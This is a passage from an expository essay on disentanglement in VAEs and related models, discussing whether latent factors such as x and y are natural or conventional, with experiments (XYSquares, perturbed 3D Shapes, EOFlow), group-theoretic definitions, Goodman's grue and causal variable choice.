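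For a round blob, a equals b and the factor is 1, so every rotation gives the same error. But models trained on round blobs have separated x from y, both in *WeLa-VAE* and in the experiment with white spots. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* proposes that latents align with factors that contribute unequally to the reconstruction. This could explain why position separates from size, but not why x separates from y, because x and y always received equal shares of capacity when the paper's team trained a simplified model on dSprites and gradually raised its capacity.

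The range of latent positions across the dataset may explain the match. According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, the diagonal noise in VAEs favours perpendicular directions around each image, and the standard bell curve favours latents that are independent across the whole dataset. Together, these pressures can exclude alternatives that neither would exclude alone.

Suppose a round blob can take any position in the 40-pixel-wide square from the impossibility theorem. One latent encodes x and the other y, and each follows a standard normal distribution over the dataset. At the position (36, 20), near the right edge, one unit of the x latent moves the blob about 7 pixels, while one unit of the y latent moves it about 16. The x step is smaller because a normal distribution thins out towards its ends, so the same number of positions takes up more of the latent's range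 there. Rotating the two latents by 45 degrees, as in the theorem, keeps them independent, but they no longer move the blob in perpendicular directions at that point, and the error from noise rises by about 36%. Straight diagonal axes across the square would be perpendicular everywhere, but the coordinates along them would not be independent.

Even for a round blob, x and y can have an advantage because the designer placed the blobs in a square whose sides follow those axes. If the positions filled a disc instead, distance and angle from the centre would be perpendicular and independent, although a single latent for the angle would still have to jump in value somewhere around the circle.

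### What the loss treats as close

Confusion between neighbours orders the latents correctly only if images with similar factor values also have similar pixels. Michlo and colleagues examined this condition by defining the perceived distance between two images as the model's reconstruction loss for producing one in place of the other. With the usual loss, this is the average squared difference between their pixels. They measured the average perceived distance between dSprites images that differ in only one factor.

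| What differs between the two images | Average perceived distance |
|---|---|
| Vertical position | 0.058 |
| Horizontal position | 0.056 |
| Scale | 0.025 |
| Shape | 0.021 |
| Orientation | 0.017 |
| Randomly chosen pair | 0.075 |

The order matches the experiment on the simplified model, which encoded position first, then scale, then shape and orientation as its capacity grew. In most of the standard datasets, perceived distance tended to grow with the difference in factor values. The exception was Cars3D, a set of car images on which models usually score worse.

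Michlo and colleagues also point out that random pairs of images are farther apart than pairs that differ in one factor, and take this as evidence that the designers' factors match natural axes in the data. This is weak evidence, because changing one property usually alters an image less than changing all of them, whichever coordinates describe the properties. Two dSprites images that differed only in the shape's distance from a corner of the image would probably also be closer together than a random pair.

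Their stronger evidence comes from a dataset designed to break the match. XYSquares contains 64 by 64 pixel images of three squares, one red, one green and one blue. Each square is 8 by 8 pixels and can occupy any cell of an 8 by 8 grid, which gives six factors and 262,144 images. Because neighbouring cells do not overlap, moving a square to any other cell switches off 64 colour values and switches on 64 others. The perceived distance is therefore always 128 out of 12,288 values, or 0.0104, however far the square moves and in whatever direction. The loss lets a model distinguish which square has moved, but it does not favour arranging the 64 cells in rows and columns.

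Michlo and colleagues trained two models, a β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, on XYSquares and four standard datasets. Ada-GVAE receives pairs of images that share some factor values, and averages the latents that appear not to have changed between them. They tried eight values of β and two different numbers of latents, and judged each model by its best run. Even the best runs on XYSquares had extremely low MIG and DCI disentanglement scores compared with those on the standard datasets, although the results appear only as plots.

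The team then improved the match in two ways. First, they moved the grid positions closer together so that neighbouring squares overlapped, and scores rose as the spacing fell from 8 pixels to 1. Second, they left the images unchanged and added a loss term that compares blurred copies of the original and the reconstruction. The blur averages over a 63 by 63 pixel window, so even squares on opposite sides of the canvas overlap and the distance between them affects the loss. This second change greatly improved scores for both models.

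The second repair changed neither the images nor the factors, so it shows clearly that the choice of loss can determine whether a model finds the designer's factors. Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement in VAEs is "largely accidental", which they see as support for their view that the factors are subjective. They expect better results to require a researcher to adapt the perceived distances to the task.

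The experiment supports the claim about VAEs better than the claim about factors. A pixel-by-pixel loss ignores which pixels are next to each other, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change any perceived distances. The blurred term adds information about which pixels are close together. This information is a fact about space rather than a personal preference. It gives a reason to describe the squares by their positions on a plane, though not by itself a reason to prefer x and y to other coordinates on that plane.

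### Small changes to the images

Zietlow and colleagues tested whether the match would survive small changes to standard datasets. They trained β-VAEs from many random starts and picked runs with very high and very low MIG. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based on the image's factor values. The patterns made the images easier to reconstruct from the low-scoring models' latents and harder to reconstruct from the high-scoring models'. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in 3D Shapes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every image kept its original factor values.

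The table gives the average MIG over ten random seeds for models trained on the original images, the altered images, and images with random noise of the same maximum size.

| Model | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Random noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
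| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On 3D Shapes, the patterns sharply lowered every VAE's score, while random noise did no harm. The dSprites results are less convincing because random noise also lowered the scores there, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the designed patterns. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides factors such as orientation, which change few pixels in dSprites.

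Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) learns from the order of images in a sequence and does not use a VAE. Its scores barely changed, so the altered images still contained enough information to recover the factors. SlowVAE also uses sequences but relies on the usual VAE mechanism as well, and its score on 3D Shapes fell by three quarters, so using information about time did not prevent the drop.

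On the original 3D Shapes images, Zietlow and colleagues plotted two latents from each of four low-scoring models and found nearly the same pattern in all four. Wall hue corresponded to the angle around the centre of the plane, and viewing orientation to the distance from it. Converting these latents to polar coordinates would largely separate the two factors. The arrangement also keeps the hue circle unbroken. At least some of the variation between random seeds therefore came from models learning different coordinate systems, only one of which scores well on MIG.

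### Accident or real structure

Zietlow and colleagues attribute the success of VAEs mostly to the structure of the benchmarks, and leave open whether real-world images have a similar structure. Another possible explanation is that designers and training losses are sensitive to the same features of the world. A designer lists position, size and colour because people notice these properties, and people may notice them partly because changing them alters an image in large and regular ways. If so, the match between the model's factors and the designer's has a common cause and should also appear in real-world images.

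Colour offers a test because its statistics in natural images come from the world, not from a benchmark. Removing the correlations between the responses of the eye's colour receptors to natural scenes gives one axis for brightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, 2026) looked for these axes in the VAEs of five image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. They approximated each encoder by a matrix and computed the image patterns it responds to most strongly. In all five, these patterns included variations in brightness and in the two pairs of opposing colours.

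This method returns perpendicular patterns regardless of how the latents are oriented, so it does not show that single latents follow these axes. In a smaller experiment that does address this, Santamaria and colleagues trained a VAE with only three latent channels on photographs. One channel controlled brightness, and the other two controlled the opposing colours. In larger models, single channels usually mixed several colours, and large changes to them also altered edges and textures.

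These results support the idea that natural images can favour some axes without a designer's help, but they do not show that diagonal noise is the cause. A plain autoencoder with three channels and no noise learned almost the same axes, which Rolínek and colleagues' mechanism does not predict. The VAEs of image generators also use a β of about one millionth, far below the values in disentanglement research.

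The results also do not show that the designers' factors are the right ones. Brightness and the two opposing pairs differ from both RGB channels and hue, so a model that followed the statistics of photographs could score badly against the colour labels of 3D Shapes or Color-dSprites. The common cause explains more convincingly why models separate position from size than why they choose x and y. That choice depends on the object's shape and the range of positions, both of which the designer sets. Even the separation of different properties can be fragile, as the faint patterns in 3D Shapes showed.

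Allen judges factors by the structure of the data. When Gaussian factors affect the data linearly, Allen argues that the designer's original axes have no bearing on the data, so losing their rotation is not a failure to identify the factors. Allen treats the principal directions as the true components. On this view, if a model finds those directions but scores badly against other axes, the labels are at fault. The theorem requires the directions to differ in variance, so it does not select any axes when two directions have equal effects, as they do for small movements of a round blob.

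## Definitions relative to a chosen decomposition, and the search for a natural one

Allen looks for factors in the directions along which the data vary most. Higgins and colleagues instead based their 2018 definition of disentanglement on the changes that can happen to the things in the images. They took the idea from physics, where studying transformations that leave some property of a system unchanged has explained conservation laws and predicted new particles. Their definition replaces the list of factors with a collection of such transformations, but someone still has to decide how to divide the collection.

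### Factors as operations

Their main example is a grid world with one object. The object can step left, right, up or down, and its colour can move step by step around a circle of hues. If the object steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge, so it can always keep moving in the same direction.

Each of these operations has another that undoes it, and doing two in a row gives an operation of the same kind, so together they form what mathematicians call a group. This group splits into three smaller groups: horizontal steps, vertical steps and hue steps. Every operation combines one member of each, in any order.

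Let w be a state of the world, g an operation on it, and f the map that leads from the state, through its image, to the model's latents. Higgins and colleagues require that

f(g · w) = g · f(w).

The definition requires that moving the object and then encoding its image give the same result as encoding the image and then making a corresponding change to the latents. The latent space must also divide into subspaces, one for each of the smaller groups into which the group of transformations is split, so that horizontal steps, for example, change only the horizontal subspace. A representation that meets these conditions is disentangled with respect to that way of splitting the group, which is called a decomposition.

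The same representation can therefore be disentangled relative to one decomposition and entangled relative to another. Suppose an encoder returns the object's hue and its distance and angle from a corner. This representation is disentangled relative to (position, colour), because steps change only the two position latents and hue changes affect only the hue latent, but it is entangled relative to (x, y, colour), because a horizontal step changes both distance and angle. Higgins and colleagues accept this and think it can be useful, since tasks differ in how much detail they need.

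The definition also does not specify which coordinates to use inside a subspace, so it allows RGB or hue for colour and any rotation of the position axes. A subspace does not have to coincide with a single latent, so even a model with latents for x + y and x − y counts as disentangled relative to (x, y, colour). Horizontal steps move its code along one diagonal of the latent plane, and vertical steps move it along the other. If x and y were the only factors, those two latents would have a DCI disentanglement of 0.

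Definitions that do not use groups also depend on a prior choice. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared several definitions in a common mathematical language. They assume that the data come from a given list of separate factors and that the components of the model's code are known in advance. Because their framework fixes these components before comparing them with the factors, it treats a rotated code as entangled, even though the rotation keeps all the information.

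### A split that mixes position and hue

Some alternative decompositions only split a factor into smaller ones. Higgins and colleagues suggest that a circle of N positions may split further whenever N is not prime, giving N = 4 as an example. But a circle of four does not split, because the only smaller group inside it consists of staying put and moving two places. A circle of six does split, because a position from 0 to 5 is fully determined by whether it is odd or even and by its remainder after division by 3. Moving three places changes only whether the position is odd or even, and moving two places changes only the remainder. By the definition, these two properties are separate factors of horizontal position, although a single step changes both.

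Other decompositions mix properties that people would keep apart. For example, an object might have one of twelve horizontal positions and one of twelve hues, each numbered from 0 to 11 around a circle, so that 0 follows 11. One such decomposition replaces the step right with a glide, which moves the object one place to the right and advances its hue by one.

Any change made with plain steps and hue steps can also be made with glides and hue steps, since a glide followed by one hue step back is a plain step right. The order of glides and hue steps doesn't matter either, so the group splits into glides and hue steps as well as it does into plain steps and hue steps. The coordinates that match this split are x and hue − x.

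| | x | Hue | Hue − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| After a plain step right | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| After a glide | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After a hue step | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose an encoder has two latents, x and hue − x. A glide changes only the first latent, and a hue step changes only the second. The encoder is therefore disentangled relative to the new decomposition into glides and hue steps, but entangled relative to the usual one.

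The abstract group gives no reason to prefer either decomposition, because both consist of two circles of twelve steps, and the steps can be taken in any order with the same result. There are 144 ways to split these moves into two such circles, and only one keeps position and hue separate. Statistical independence does not distinguish the two decompositions either, because if every combination of x and hue is equally common, so is every combination of x and hue − x.

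The coordinate x belongs to both factor sets, but changing x alone keeps the hue the same in one set and advances it in the other. Spirtes makes the same point about experiments in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables are included. One of his examples uses two abstract variables with two possible values each, and a third that records whether they are equal. The first two could be the faces of a copper coin and a silver coin, so that the third records whether the faces match. If the other variable included is the copper coin's face, changing the match alone means turning over the silver coin. If it is the silver coin's face, it means turning over the copper one.

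### Operations that do not split

An observer cannot choose just any decomposition. For example, rotations in three dimensions cannot be divided into independent rotations about a left–right, a front–back and a vertical axis, because the order of the rotations matters. If a pencil stands upright, a quarter turn about the left–right axis tips it forward, and a quarter turn about the front–back axis then only spins it about its own length, leaving it pointing forward. In the opposite order, the first turn tips the pencil sideways and the second only spins it, leaving it pointing sideways. Choosing three different axes does not help. Higgins and colleagues conclude that a representation should keep all rotations of an object in one subspace, which can still be separate from the subspace for its colour.

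*Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective* (Qiu, 2022) proves a general version of this limit. It treats a factor as a continuous change, such as gradually brightening a portrait. A set of distinct factors can serve as coordinates for the data, at least within a small region, if and only if the changes commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied never matters.

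Requiring factors to commute can rule out the operations that a designer used to make a dataset. Suppose a program makes images by shifting a portrait and rotating it about the centre of the canvas. If it shifts first and then rotates by 45 degrees, increasing the horizontal shift moves the portrait along a slanted line. If it rotates first and then shifts, changing the rotation turns the portrait about its own centre. Either way, one setting does not have the effect its name describes, and Qiu's theorem shows that no other model could avoid the mismatch. This weakens the argument that the true factors are the inputs to the rendering program. The problem does not arise in dSprites, because each shape rotates about its own centre, and that rotation commutes with shifts.

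Commutativity does not determine the choice between Cartesian and polar coordinates, because horizontal and vertical shifts commute, and so do moving away from the origin and turning around it. Requiring commutativity only rules out combining operations from the two sets. For example, starting from (1, 0), moving right by 1 and then making a quarter turn counterclockwise around the origin leads to (0, 2), while turning first leads to (1, 1).

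Qiu's criterion is also more permissive about rotations than the definition of Higgins and colleagues. Heading, pitch and roll describe an aircraft's orientation, and over a limited range these coordinates can be adjusted in any order. But increasing the pitch rotates the aircraft about an axis that depends on its heading. Orientation therefore has one factor if a factor must be the same physical operation in every state, and three if it need not be.

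### Finding the split by acting

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract group often gives no clue to a useful decomposition. They expect an agent to discover the world's natural decomposition by acting and noticing which properties stay the same under which changes. They suggest, for example, that experiments with gravity could separate vertical from horizontal movement. That seems right, but gravity singles out only the vertical direction, so every pair of perpendicular axes in the horizontal plane remains equally good.

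They did not test this idea. Their demonstration used a VAE trained on still images of the grid world, with shades of grey instead of hues. Its latents followed x, y and shade but did not capture the way the world wraps around. The group gives no reason to prefer this split over the mixed ones, so the training pressures described in the previous section probably explain it.

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) proved in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that still images cannot show how the operations act. If an object can be red, green or blue, one step around the hue circle might lead from red to green or from red to blue. Both worlds contain the same states and produce the same images. With ten hues there are 362,880 possible orders. To tell them apart, a model needs records of an image, an action and the image that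 followed.

Experiments tested this in a wrap-around world where a disc could move left, right, up or down. In one, a VAE learned x and y from still images, and a second network then learned how each action changed those latents, including the jump from one edge to the other. In another, a model called Forward-VAE learned the latents and the effects of the actions together. It used two latents for x and two for y so that each coordinate could trace a circle. Each action multiplied the latents by its own matrix.

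This is good evidence that a model can learn how actions work, but it doesn't show that acting reveals the natural factors, because the researchers decided in advance which latents each action could affect. The matrices for left and right, for example, could alter only one pair of latents. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also say it is still unclear how to discover the symmetries of a world, and propose using the agent's actions in their place. They point out that not every action qualifies, since some, such as eating an item, may be impossible to undo.

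If actions stand in for symmetries, a different set of actions can yield different factors. If the agent's right key makes the object glide, changing its position x and its hue together, instead of step, a model that reserves separate latents for each key would learn x and hue − x. These factors would perfectly fit every transition the model saw. A wheel with colours painted around its rim behaves this way. Rolling it changes both its position and the colour at the top, while lifting and spinning it changes only the colour.

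The actions can even determine whether any split exists. For example, a robot on a grid can face in four directions. If its controls are "move east", "move north" and "turn on the spot", their order never matters, and x, y and heading are separate factors. If they are "move forward" and "turn on the spot", the order does matter. Starting at (0, 0) facing east, the robot reaches (1, 0) by moving forward and then turning left, but (0, 1) by turning left and then moving forward.

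| Available actions | Resulting factors |
|---|---|
| Step right, change hue | x and hue |
| Glide, change hue | x and hue − x |
| Move east, move north, turn on the spot | x, y and heading |
| Move forward, turn on the spot | position and heading do not separate |

Both sets of controls let the robot reach the same states and see the same images. The same is true of the coloured object, whether it uses its plain step or its glide.

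A realist could point out that an agent with a glide key can still perform a plain step by gliding and then turning the hue back. But the agent has no reason, based on the transitions, to treat this combination as one basic action and the glide as two. Acting supplies information that images lack, but the factors it reveals depend on the agent's controls. Similarly, different coordinates for velocity might suit an animal that steers and a plotter with two motors.

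### Green, grue and causal variables

Philosophers have long argued over mixed variables like hue − x. Nelson Goodman's 1955 chapter *The New Riddle of Induction* starts from David Hume's point that observations do not logically imply anything about unobserved cases, then adds a new difficulty using an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although these disagree about the colour of every other emerald.

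Grue is a smaller version of the mixed factor from the grid world. We can code an emerald's color as 0 for green and 1 for blue, and its examination as 0 if it was examined before the date and 1 otherwise. Adding the two numbers modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, gives 0 for everything grue and 1 for everything "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise.

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* gives Goodman's answer to the objection that grue is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He replies that the definitions work equally well in reverse. For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, a green thing is one that is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Likewise, someone who starts with x and hue − x has to add them to get the hue, so hue is the factor whose definition mentions position.

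Another reply appeals to what would have happened if an emerald had not been examined. A green emerald that someone examined yesterday would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Warren (2021) shows that a defender of grue can instead insist that the unexamined emerald would have been grue, and so not green. The reply works only for people who already accept that colours, and not grue-like properties, stay the same whether or not an emerald is examined.

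In the grid world, the choice of decomposition leads to different predictions when a model has seen only some of the combinations. Suppose every object in the training images is at position 0 and is red (hue 0), so hue − x is also 0. Someone who expects hue to stay the same elsewhere predicts that an object at position 4 will be red, while someone who expects hue − x to stay the same predicts that it will be green (hue 4). Observing an object at position 4 would show which prediction is right. A dataset such as dSprites already contains every combination, so it leaves no unseen combinations to predict.

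Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used to predict successfully. This explains the preference for green, but it makes the choice depend on the history of a language.

In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) applied the puzzle to the variables in causal models, building on an example by Spirtes. Two particles sit at positions P₁ and P₂ on a line and stay there unless something moves them. The variables C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂ describe the same particles. They also stay constant unless something changes them, and together they determine both positions.

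| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0 and leave P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4 and leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both C and D, and changing C alone moves both particles, so a simple action in one description looks like a combination of actions in the other.

Eberhardt takes the example to suggest that there may be no "correct" set of causal variables. He extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. He then examines the possibility of intervening on the system and a preference for simpler systems as potential ways to choose between variable sets.

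Intervention alone is not enough to identify a natural decomposition, because both descriptions of the particles have actions that change one variable at a time. Simplicity can do more to favor one description over another. Spirtes considers a system in which A causes B and nothing else happens. If C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B replace A and B, the single causal arrow becomes a loop in which C and D affect each other, and their noise terms become correlated. At the time, Spirtes knew of no reliable method for learning such a system from data.

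But simplicity does not always single out one description. If the particles' positions follow independent bell curves of equal width, their sum and difference are also independent, so a description by sum and difference is as simple as one by P₁ and P₂.

### Laws, conventions and uses

The realists' best case combines stable laws with separate interventions. Suppose a sensor opens a gate for red objects wherever they are. The gate opens when the hue is 0 in the usual factors, but in the mixed factors it opens when x and hue − x add up to 0, a condition that involves both. The usual factors also describe real paint better, since it reflects the same wavelengths after someone moves it. Every such regularity would be more complicated to state in the mixed factors.

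This is a strong reason to separate position from colour, but it comes from knowledge about paint and light, not from the group or the images. It is also little help in choosing coordinates. The laws of motion have the same form whichever way the axes point. When a ball rolls freely across a table, its x and y change at a steady rate but its distance from a corner does not, which favours Cartesian coordinates. For a planet in a circular orbit, distance from the sun is constant and the angle changes steadily, so polar coordinates are simpler.

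Interventions can also favour some variables over others when the variables describe things in different places. Spirtes notes that changing C without changing D would require moving two separate particles at the same instant by matching amounts. No mechanism could do this reliably without a faster-than-light signal. The argument supports giving separate objects separate factors, but it is less useful for the position and hue of a single object, which are in the same place. Spirtes expects the same difficulty with many variables in psychology and economics, such as inflation and national income, and doubts that this notion of a local change suits most causal research.

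Conventionalists can grant that laws look simpler in some coordinates and still deny that those coordinates are the true ones. Qiu leaves meaning out of the definition of a factor, calling meaning a subjective quality for the observer to interpret. Data usually have several meaningful coordinate systems, and Qiu regards the choice among them as arbitrary. The properties these systems share, such as the number of dimensions and the commutativity of the factors, do not depend on the observer. Qiu draws a similar conclusion from the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which is that a researcher who wants a particular set of coordinates has to fix it independently of the data.

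The equipment that produces the data can also favour one set of factors. Higgins and colleagues say that how the world produces an observation may depend on the observer's perceptual system. For example, if a camera has a filter that passes a hue that shifts steadily from left to right, an object looks brightest where its hue matches the filter, so its brightness depends on hue − x. A realist would reply that the filter works only because each strip of glass always passes the same wavelengths, and that explaining the camera still requires hue and position separately. I see no similar reply for x and y, since a camera turned by 45 degrees works in exactly the same way.

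A change of convention can also complicate a causal analysis. Measuring height in feet instead of inches changes no causal conclusion, as Spirtes observes, but replacing A and B with C and D turned one arrow into a loop. A conventionalist can answer that this complication matters only to someone who wants to work out causes, which comes close to saying that the right factors depend on the task.

The coloured wheel illustrates this third position. While the wheel rolls without slipping, its position x and the hue at the top change together, and hue − x stays constant. If the wheel spins on ice, hue − x changes. An engineer who wants to detect skidding therefore needs hue − x, the factor that looked unnatural in the grid world, while someone sorting wheels by paint has no use for it.

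Facts about the system determine which variables serve a given purpose, so the choice is not a matter of taste. A well-known example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL cholesterol, which Spirtes describes as causing heart attacks, and HDL cholesterol, which he describes as preventing them. A treatment that raises the total could do harm or good depending on which part it raises, so the total is a poor variable for predicting the effects of a treatment. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses this ambiguity to examine when a variable is fit to serve as a cause at all.

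In *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, Rice (2025) argues that scientists should justify their variables by the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to them, and calls this practical constraint the "tyranny of availability". The argument closely fits disentanglement benchmarks, where the rendered images already come with labels for x and y.

Many tasks still do not determine which coordinates to use. A robot arm that has to pick up an object needs the object's position, but its software can convert distance and angle into x and y in a few operations. The task therefore requires position without requiring a particular way of dividing it into coordinates. Higgins and colleagues also leave position undivided when they choose position and colour as the natural decomposition.

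## Geometric assumptions that single out one set of factors

Independence, groups of operations and most tasks do not determine which coordinates should describe a position. Since 2021, several papers have tried to settle such questions with geometric assumptions. Some of these assumptions concern how each factor changes the data, and others concern which factor values occur together. A few combinations of these assumptions imply that only one set of factors fits.

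### Perpendicular effects

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) turned a principle from causal research into a condition on the decoder. The principle is that the separate parts of a data-generating process do not influence or carry information about one another. When several people are talking in a room full of microphones, for example, it implies that the speakers have not arranged their positions to suit each other or the microphones, so each voice should affect the recordings in its own way.

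Suppose a decoder turns latents z₁, …, z_d into data values x₁, …, x_n, such as the pixels of an image. Its Jacobian J is the table of derivatives

J_ij = ∂x_i / ∂z_j.

Column j of J lists how fast each pixel changes as latent j increases, so we can picture it as an arrow in the space of images. In an orthogonal decoder, the arrows of different latents are perpendicular at every point, so the matrix JᵀJ, called the metric, is zero off its diagonal. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the arrows.

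The penalty for departing from this condition is

C = E[Σ_j log ‖J_j‖ − log √det(JᵀJ)],

where ‖J_j‖ is the length of column j. The square root is the volume of the slanted box that the arrows span. For given lengths, that volume is largest when the arrows are perpendicular, and it then equals the product of the lengths, so C is 0. With two latents whose arrows meet at an angle α, the expression in brackets is simply −log sin α, which is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.14 at 60 degrees and 1.75 at 10 degrees.

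Reordering the latents or rescaling each one separately does not affect the penalty, as *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) points out. The original theory assumed that the data had as many values as there were latents. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023), Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues extended it to data with more values than latents, as is usual with images.

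In the simplest test, each data point is a position in the plane. The table shows how the position moves when each latent increases.

| Latents | Effect of the first | Effect of the second | JᵀJ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 0 |
| Axes turned by θ | (cos θ, sin θ) | (−sin θ, cos θ) | diag(1, 1) | 0 |
| Distance r and angle φ | (cos φ, sin φ) | (−r sin φ, r cos φ) | diag(1, r²) | 0 |
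| x and x + y | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | not diagonal | 0.35 |

Cartesian coordinates, every rotated version of them and polar coordinates all satisfy the condition. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* uses polar coordinates to illustrate an orthogonal map. For a map to be conformal, all the arrows at a point must also have equal length. Polar coordinates don't meet this requirement, because their arrows have lengths 1 and r. But if the first latent is the logarithm of the distance instead of the distance itself, both arrows have length r and the map is conformal.

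The orthogonality condition excludes some factor sets that the abstract group allowed, such as x and hue − x in the grid world. The matching operations are glides, which move and recolour the object, and hue steps, which only recolour it. Because both recolour the object, their effects on the image cannot be perpendicular if moving and recolouring are perpendicular, as they are for an object on a black background. However, the condition does not exclude every mixture of position and hue. If one unit of each always changes the image by the same amount, their sum and difference also have perpendicular effects.

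Whether two effects are perpendicular also depends on how we measure the data. If a sensor stretches horizontal distances by a factor of two, x and y remain perpendicular, but the arrows for distance and angle meet at 127 degrees at points 45 degrees from the x axis. Images of the elongated blob from an earlier section behave the same way, because a shift across the blob moves the image twice as far in pixel space as an equal shift along it. Stretching removes ordinary polar coordinates from the list, but the ambiguity remains because the stretched plane has its own rotated and polar coordinates.

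### Features that return in every run

Orthogonality can make training more consistent, although it does not single out one set of factors in the standard example. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe added the penalty to a normalizing flow, an invertible network with as many latents as there are data values. An ordinary flow assigns the same probability to the data however its Gaussian latents are rotated, so its training favours no particular axes. Rotating the latents usually does change the penalty. Computing every column of the Jacobian would be slow, so their model, the entropy-ordered flow (EOFlow), estimates the penalty from one randomly chosen column per image. Each training step takes about 2.5 times as long as for a plain flow.

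They trained the models on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels. To compare two runs, they looked at how each latent changed the same images, after adjusting each model's arrows to the nearest perpendicular set. They then paired the latents of the two runs and averaged the squared cosine of the angle between their arrows. They counted a feature as reproduced if this average was at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

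| Model | Latents | Features reproduced in another run |
|---|---|---|
| EOFlow, 500 passes through the data | 2,352 | 154 |
| EOFlow, 300 passes | 2,352 | 121 |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 15.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 10.3 |
| β-VAE | 32 | 9.7 |
| Plain flow | 2,352 | 0 |
| Principal component analysis | 2,352 | 653 |

The best comparison is between the EOFlow and the plain flow, which differ only in the penalty. The VAEs had only 32 latents, so they could not have reproduced 150 features, although FactorVAE, the best of them, left about 12 latents unused.

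Galperin and Köthe also trained EOFlows after applying the same pixel shuffle to every image. Once they put the pixels back in order, the features matched those of the original models, including local ones such as the direction of a person's gaze. The network therefore did not need information about which pixels were neighbours. But shuffling preserves all angles between vectors in pixel space, so the experiment does not test whether the features depend on how the images are measured. Converting the images from RGB to HSV would change those angles and could yield other features.

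A reproducible feature need not be one of the factors that generated the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where training gives consistent results, from structural identifiability, where those results are also correct. Structural identifiability requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Galperin and Köthe aim only for statistical identifiability, because nobody knows the true process that generates photographs of faces.

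Principal component analysis reproduced more than four times as many features as the best EOFlow, but only because its formula always selects the directions of greatest variance. Similarly, a program that always described positions by distance and angle from the top left corner would be perfectly consistent, even on a dataset built from x and y coordinates.

EOFlows did not match the designers' factors especially well either. On dSprites, the penalty strength that gave the most reproducible features on CelebA led to a DCI disentanglement of 0.07 and a MIG of 0.14. A penalty one-tenth as strong raised these to 0.19 and 0.26, about level with the VAEs. The low scores could mean that the features were mixtures of factors, or that they formed another orthogonal factor set. The researchers did not report reproducibility on dSprites, so the features could also have been unstable.

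### Every combination of values

Orthogonality needs a second assumption to single out one set of factors. The older results assumed that the factors are statistically independent. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved in 2022 that independent factors are identifiable if the decoder is conformal and the factors' distributions meet mild conditions. For orthogonal decoders in general, it proved only that small, gradual changes to the true solution cannot lead to a false one. It left open whether false solutions exist far from the true one.

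*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, by Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, replaces independence with the weaker requirement that the support include every combination of factor values. The support then fills a box once each factor has a suitable scale. The factors may still be correlated. The requirement can hold when the value of one factor makes a particular value of another 90% likely, but it fails when that value becomes certain, because other combinations are then impossible.

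The theorem applies to smooth, invertible, orthogonal decoders with this full, bounded support. Under two technical conditions described below, any two such decoders that produce the same data must have the same factors, apart from their order and the scale of each one.

In the paper's example of a ball on a field, independence favours x and y as the factors if the ball's position is uniformly distributed over the field. The paper argues that x and y are preferable even without independence, because all combinations of them can occur. This is right for a square field, where distance and angle from a corner cannot occur in all combinations because the range of possible angles depends on the distance.

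The argument depends on the shape of the field, though. Suppose the ball can be anywhere between 1 and 2 metres from a post, at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees. Every distance occurs with every angle, but not every x occurs with every y. Each can be 0.5, but not at the same time, because that point is only 0.71 metres from the post. The same theorem now selects polar coordinates.

| Region of positions | All combinations of x and y | All combinations along diagonal axes | All combinations of distance and angle |
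|---|---|---|---|
| Square with sides along x and y | yes | no | no |
| Same square turned by 45° | no | yes | no |
| Sector of a ring | no | no | yes, from the ring's centre |
| Disc | no | no | yes, from the disc's centre |

The theorem does not apply to the last row. All angles describe the same point at the centre of a disc, so the decoder is not invertible there. The angle also has no beginning or end.

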